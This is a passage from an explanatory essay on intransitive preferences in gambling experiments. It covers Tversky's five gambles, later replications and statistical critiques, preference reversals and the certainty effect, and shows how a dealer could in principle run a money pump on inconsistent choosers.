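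The argument is much less useful to someone who cares only about their own lifespan. The ticket the dying person takes from the devil determines almost everything they care about, so there is little background uncertainty to make one ticket dominate another. They still have to decide how much the extra years are worth.

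## Do people accept such series of gambles?

In experiments with small sums of money, most participants don't calculate expected values. Some will trade payoff size for probability in one large step but refuse a series of small trades with the same end result. Others accept the small trades and then pay to undo them.

### Tversky's five gambles

The psychologist Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, ran the best-known experiment. His five gambles form a series of trades towards probability:

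| Gamble | Payoff | Probability | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | 7/24 | $1.46 |
| B | $4.75 | 8/24 | $1.58 |
| C | $4.50 | 9/24 | $1.69 |
| D | $4.25 | 10/24 | $1.77 |
| E | $4.00 | 11/24 | $1.83 |

Each step down the table raises the probability by 10% to 14% and cuts the payoff by 5% or 6%. An agent whose utility is proportional to money should therefore accept every step. A more cautious agent, such as one with square-root utility, has even more reason to accept.

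Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates by repeatedly asking which of two gambles they would rather play. He was looking for people who usually took the larger payoff when the gambles were neighbours in the table, but took the better odds when choosing between A and E. Eight of the 18 did this. These eight then chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions, knowing that they would play one of their choices for real money. The cards gave the payoff in dollars but showed the probability only as the black part of a spinner, which made small differences in the odds hard to judge.

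Six of the eight had cyclic preferences, and by Tversky's own statistical test the cycles were significant for five. One student's choices show the pattern clearly:

| Distance between the two gambles | Student took the larger payoff |
|---|---|
| One step (such as A and B) | 65 of 80 times |
| Two steps | 39 of 60 times |
| Three steps | 17 of 40 times |
| Four steps (A and E) | 3 of 20 times |

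The student usually refused to give up 25 cents for slightly better odds, but nearly always gave up a dollar for much better odds. No fixed set of utilities can explain both patterns, because if each of the four small steps from A to E fails the ratio test, the full jump from A to E must fail too.

A dealer could exploit this student with trades that give up probability for a larger payoff. The student would start with E, and the dealer would offer another 25 cents at slightly worse odds, four times in a row. The student would end up with A, which has an expected payoff about a fifth lower, and would then pay to switch back to E. As in the Lifespan Dilemma, the student finds each step appealing but not the whole series. Only the trade back to E increases the probability of winning, and it is the sensible one, at least for someone who isn't fond of risk. Tversky only recorded choices and didn't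 try to sell anyone the whole series.

### A rule that ignores small differences

Tversky explained the cycles with a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. "Lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In a semiorder, differences below some threshold count as ties. A person following this rule chooses the gamble with the better odds if the difference in odds exceeds the threshold, and otherwise chooses the one with the larger payoff.

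One student described almost exactly this rule after the experiment. Asked whether it could lead to cycles, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

The threshold determines how long a cycle has to be. As Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2020) explain in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, someone who ignores probability differences of up to 3/24 chooses the better odds only when comparing A with E, so their cycle runs through all five gambles. Someone who ignores only differences of 1/24 prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so three gambles are enough.

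Someone who overlooks small differences in odds is vulnerable to trades that lower the probability of winning for a larger payoff, whereas the earlier agent was vulnerable to trades in the other direction because it overlooked small payoff cuts.

The spacing of the gambles also matters. When Tversky gave the screening test to 36 other students, 13 showed the cyclic pattern. Only six did when he doubled the gaps in probability, and eight did when he kept the original probabilities but set the payoffs only ten cents apart. So a dealer who wants to exploit the rule has to choose the step sizes carefully.

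Tversky doubted that the rule was irrational. It saves effort, and it usually comes close to what a person would choose after a full comparison. But a person who uses it assumes that "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods", and Tversky had designed his gambles to exploit the rule.

He also suggested why people seldom notice their own cycles. Someone who has swapped one option for another usually compares the next offer with what they now hold, and the option they gave up may no longer be available. He imagined a customer who plans to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. The salesman suggests extras one at a time, such as power steering for $78, a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64, and each price seems negligible next to the price of the car. The customer ends up with a $2,593 car, although they would never have agreed to pay $504 for all the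 extras at once.

### Are the cycles real?

None of Tversky's students answered the same way every time, so he counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that a person's choices can look cyclic by this standard even if their preferences are never cyclic.

In their example, an academic meets a student three times a week and always picks the place closest to where she has just taught. On Mondays, the alumni centre is closest, followed by the library and then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays, the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre. On Fridays, it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni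 centre two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, even though her ranking on any given day is consistent.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. Write P(A, B) for how often someone chooses A over B. If the person has a consistent ranking at every moment, then whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C. Those two preferences must coincide at least P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1 of the time, so

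P(A, C) ≥ P(A, B) + P(B, C) − 1.

The academic just satisfies this condition, known as the triangle inequality. It requires her to choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3 of the time, and she does so exactly 1/3 of the time. A colleague who chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time to satisfy it. If he does so only 70% of the time, changes of mood or location can't explain his choices.

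Six of Tversky's eight students broke the triangle inequality, but only one violation was statistically significant. Tversky had picked those eight for their apparent cycles, so one significant violation is weak evidence. Regenwetter and colleagues then reran the experiment with 18 students they hadn't screened, using Tversky's gambles at modern prices and two new sets. Only one student significantly broke the inequality.

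Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, gave Tversky's gambles to hundreds of people and presented each choice twice to measure how often people made mistakes. If someone has a chance e of choosing against their real preference each time, their two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). So if 32% of people change their answer, the error rate is 20%. Very few people gave the same cyclic pattern of answers twice, though slightly more did so when they saw the odds only as a picture, as Tversky's students had.

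A screening test can make cycles seem more common than they are, but a test of the triangle inequality can miss them. Birnbaum and Gutierrez point out that someone who switches between preference patterns may satisfy the inequality even if some of those patterns are cyclic.

A newer analysis gives Tversky more support. In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues combined his data with four replications, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues. For 35% of the 116 participants, they found strong support for a model in which majority choices form a cycle. For 23%, the best-supported models also violated the triangle inequality, which shifting moods alone can't explain.

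These percentages don't measure how common cycles are in the general population. Two of the experiments included only people who had already shown signs of cycling, and the choices of the 26 people screened out are unavailable. Among the 18 unscreened students in the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues, four had cyclic majority choices according to the new analysis, but only one broke the triangle inequality.

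The statistical methods also give conflicting results for some individuals. Regenwetter and colleagues found that consistent but shifting preferences could easily explain the choices of the student in the table above, but Ranyard and colleagues found strong evidence against that explanation.

The semiorder fits the same student's choices acceptably, but its fixed threshold predicts a sudden switch from larger payoffs to better odds. The student switched gradually as the gambles moved further apart. Ranyard and colleagues found that a different model, also based on an idea of Tversky's, fit clearly better for this student and for most people with cyclic choices. In this model, people weigh the difference in odds against the difference in payoff instead of ignoring one of them. Cycles can still occur because several small differences in odds, judged one at a time, can carry less total weight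 than their sum judged at once.

### People who accept the small steps

Some people cycle in the other direction. They accept a series of small trades of payoff size for probability, then one large trade of probability for size that returns them to the start. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) found this pattern in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, using a method based on how long people take to choose.

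People choose more slowly, and make more mistakes, when they are close to indifferent. If someone prefers X to Y, their occasional choices of Y are mostly mistakes and so tend to be slow. The test counts how often the person chose each option within a given time limit. If they chose X more often than Y within every possible limit, they prefer X on average, provided that random errors don't systematically favour either option.

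This also deals with the case of the academic and her meeting places. If someone's utilities change from day to day, each option still has a single average utility, and a ranking based on one number per option can't contain a cycle. Shifting preferences can therefore produce a cycle in majority choices, but not one that passes this test.

One participant in a 2010 experiment did pass it:

| Offer | Accepted |
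|---|---|
| Swap $450 at 35% for $425 at 38% | 90% of the time |
| Swap $425 at 38% for $400 at 41% | 65% of the time |
| Swap $400 at 41% for $450 at 35% | 60% of the time |

The two small trades towards a higher probability of winning raise the expected payoff from $157.50 to $164, and the last trade gives up the whole gain. If utility is proportional to money, only the last trade is a mistake. Someone with these preferences could pay a small fee at each of the three trades and end up with the gamble they started with.

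Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments, one with 60 participants and one with 30. For every possible cycle, they calculated the share of people with identifiable preferences who followed it. The average was about 19% in the larger experiment and 11% in the smaller one, but some cycles were far more common. In the larger experiment, the first cycle listed, two small payoff cuts for better odds and then a switch back to the original gamble, appeared in 28 of the 48 cases where the method could identify all the preferences involved. In the smaller experiment, the first cycle listed runs in the direction Tversky predicted, and 12 of 18 people followed it.

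So a dealer couldn't assume that everyone will accept small trades in the same direction. The dealer would first need to learn whether a customer pays too little attention to small changes in payoff or in odds.

The method depends on quick choices reflecting strong preferences. If someone chooses the larger prize on impulse but the better odds after thinking, their quick choices would be mistakes, and the test could count those choices as real preferences.

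### Choosing one gamble and putting a higher price on the other

People's choices between gambles can also contradict the prices they put on them. Suppose one gamble offers a 90% chance of $10 and another a 20% chance of $45, so both have an expected payoff of $9. Many people would choose the first but ask a higher price to sell the second. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) explain these reversals by how people set a price. People start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds. If they don't adjust enough, they price the gamble with the large prize too high. Choosing between two gambles provides no such starting point, so the size of the prize has less influence.

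This loop, with invented prices, shows how a dealer could profit. Someone prefers the 90% chance of $10 to the 20% chance of $45, but values the first at $8.50 and the second at $12.

1. The dealer sells them the 20% chance of $45 for $12.
2. They swap it for the 90% chance of $10, which they prefer.
3. The dealer buys that back for $8.50.

They now hold no gamble and have lost $3.50. The swap in the middle gives them a better chance of winning a smaller payoff, and it doesn't lower their expected payoff. They lose money because they used one standard when they paid for the gamble and another when they gave it up, much like the agent that makes a fresh estimate at every offer.

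Many economists suspected that reversals would disappear if people had enough money at stake. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding by using real payments and tighter controls, but the reversals persisted. Other economists then traded against people who reversed their preferences. In a 1985 study by Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien, losing money in these trades made the reversals smaller in dollar terms but didn't eliminate them. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported in 1990 that their participants largely stopped reversing after a few rounds.

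People can therefore fall for a money pump, but they can also learn to avoid one when it quickly returns them to their original gamble with less cash. A long series of trades that swap payoff size for probability gives them much less to learn from. They end up with a different gamble, and because its odds are better, they will probably win something.

### The pull of certainty

People also tend to give extra weight to a payoff they are sure to get. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper on prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose between gambles, includes a well-known pair of choices with amounts in Israeli pounds.

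| Swap | Probability grows by a factor of | Payoff shrinks by a factor of | Most people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 at 80% for 3,000 for certain | 1.25 | 1.33 | Accept |
| 4,000 at 20% for 3,000 at 25% | 1.25 | 1.33 | Refuse |

An agent that maximises expected value must give the same answer to both offers, because the ratio test compares the same two numbers each time. Allais's example in the first section shows a similar inconsistency.

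Random errors might explain part of this. Dividing both probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected value by four, so errors have more influence on the choice between 20% and 25%. But *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues) reports new experiments in which random errors can't account for the pattern.

When someone repeatedly trades payoff size for probability, only the last trade can reach certainty, so this preference for certainty matters most there. In the example from the second section, an agent with utility equal to dollars held a 50% chance of $4,000 and refused $1,900 for certain. Someone drawn to certainty might accept, even if they would refuse to swap a 5% chance of $4,000 for a 10% chance of $1,900. A dealer could offer fair trades until the last one and profit on that. This can happen only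 once in a series, because a certain payoff can't be made more probable.

The dealer may be able to charge twice by settling the gamble in stages. Suppose someone has a 25% chance of $3,000 and pays a small fee to swap it for a 20% chance of $4,000. The dealer settles the new gamble with two draws, the first with a 25% chance of success and the second with an 80% chance. If the first draw succeeds, the person holds an 80% chance of $4,000 and will pay another fee to swap it for a certain $3,000. If that draw would also have settled the original gamble, they have paid two fees for the $3,000 they would have won anyway.

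This works best if the person thinks of the new gamble as a single 20% chance. When Kahneman and Tversky described a similar gamble in two stages and asked people to choose in advance, most ignored the first stage and picked the certain 3,000. Someone who thinks that way would not pay the first fee.
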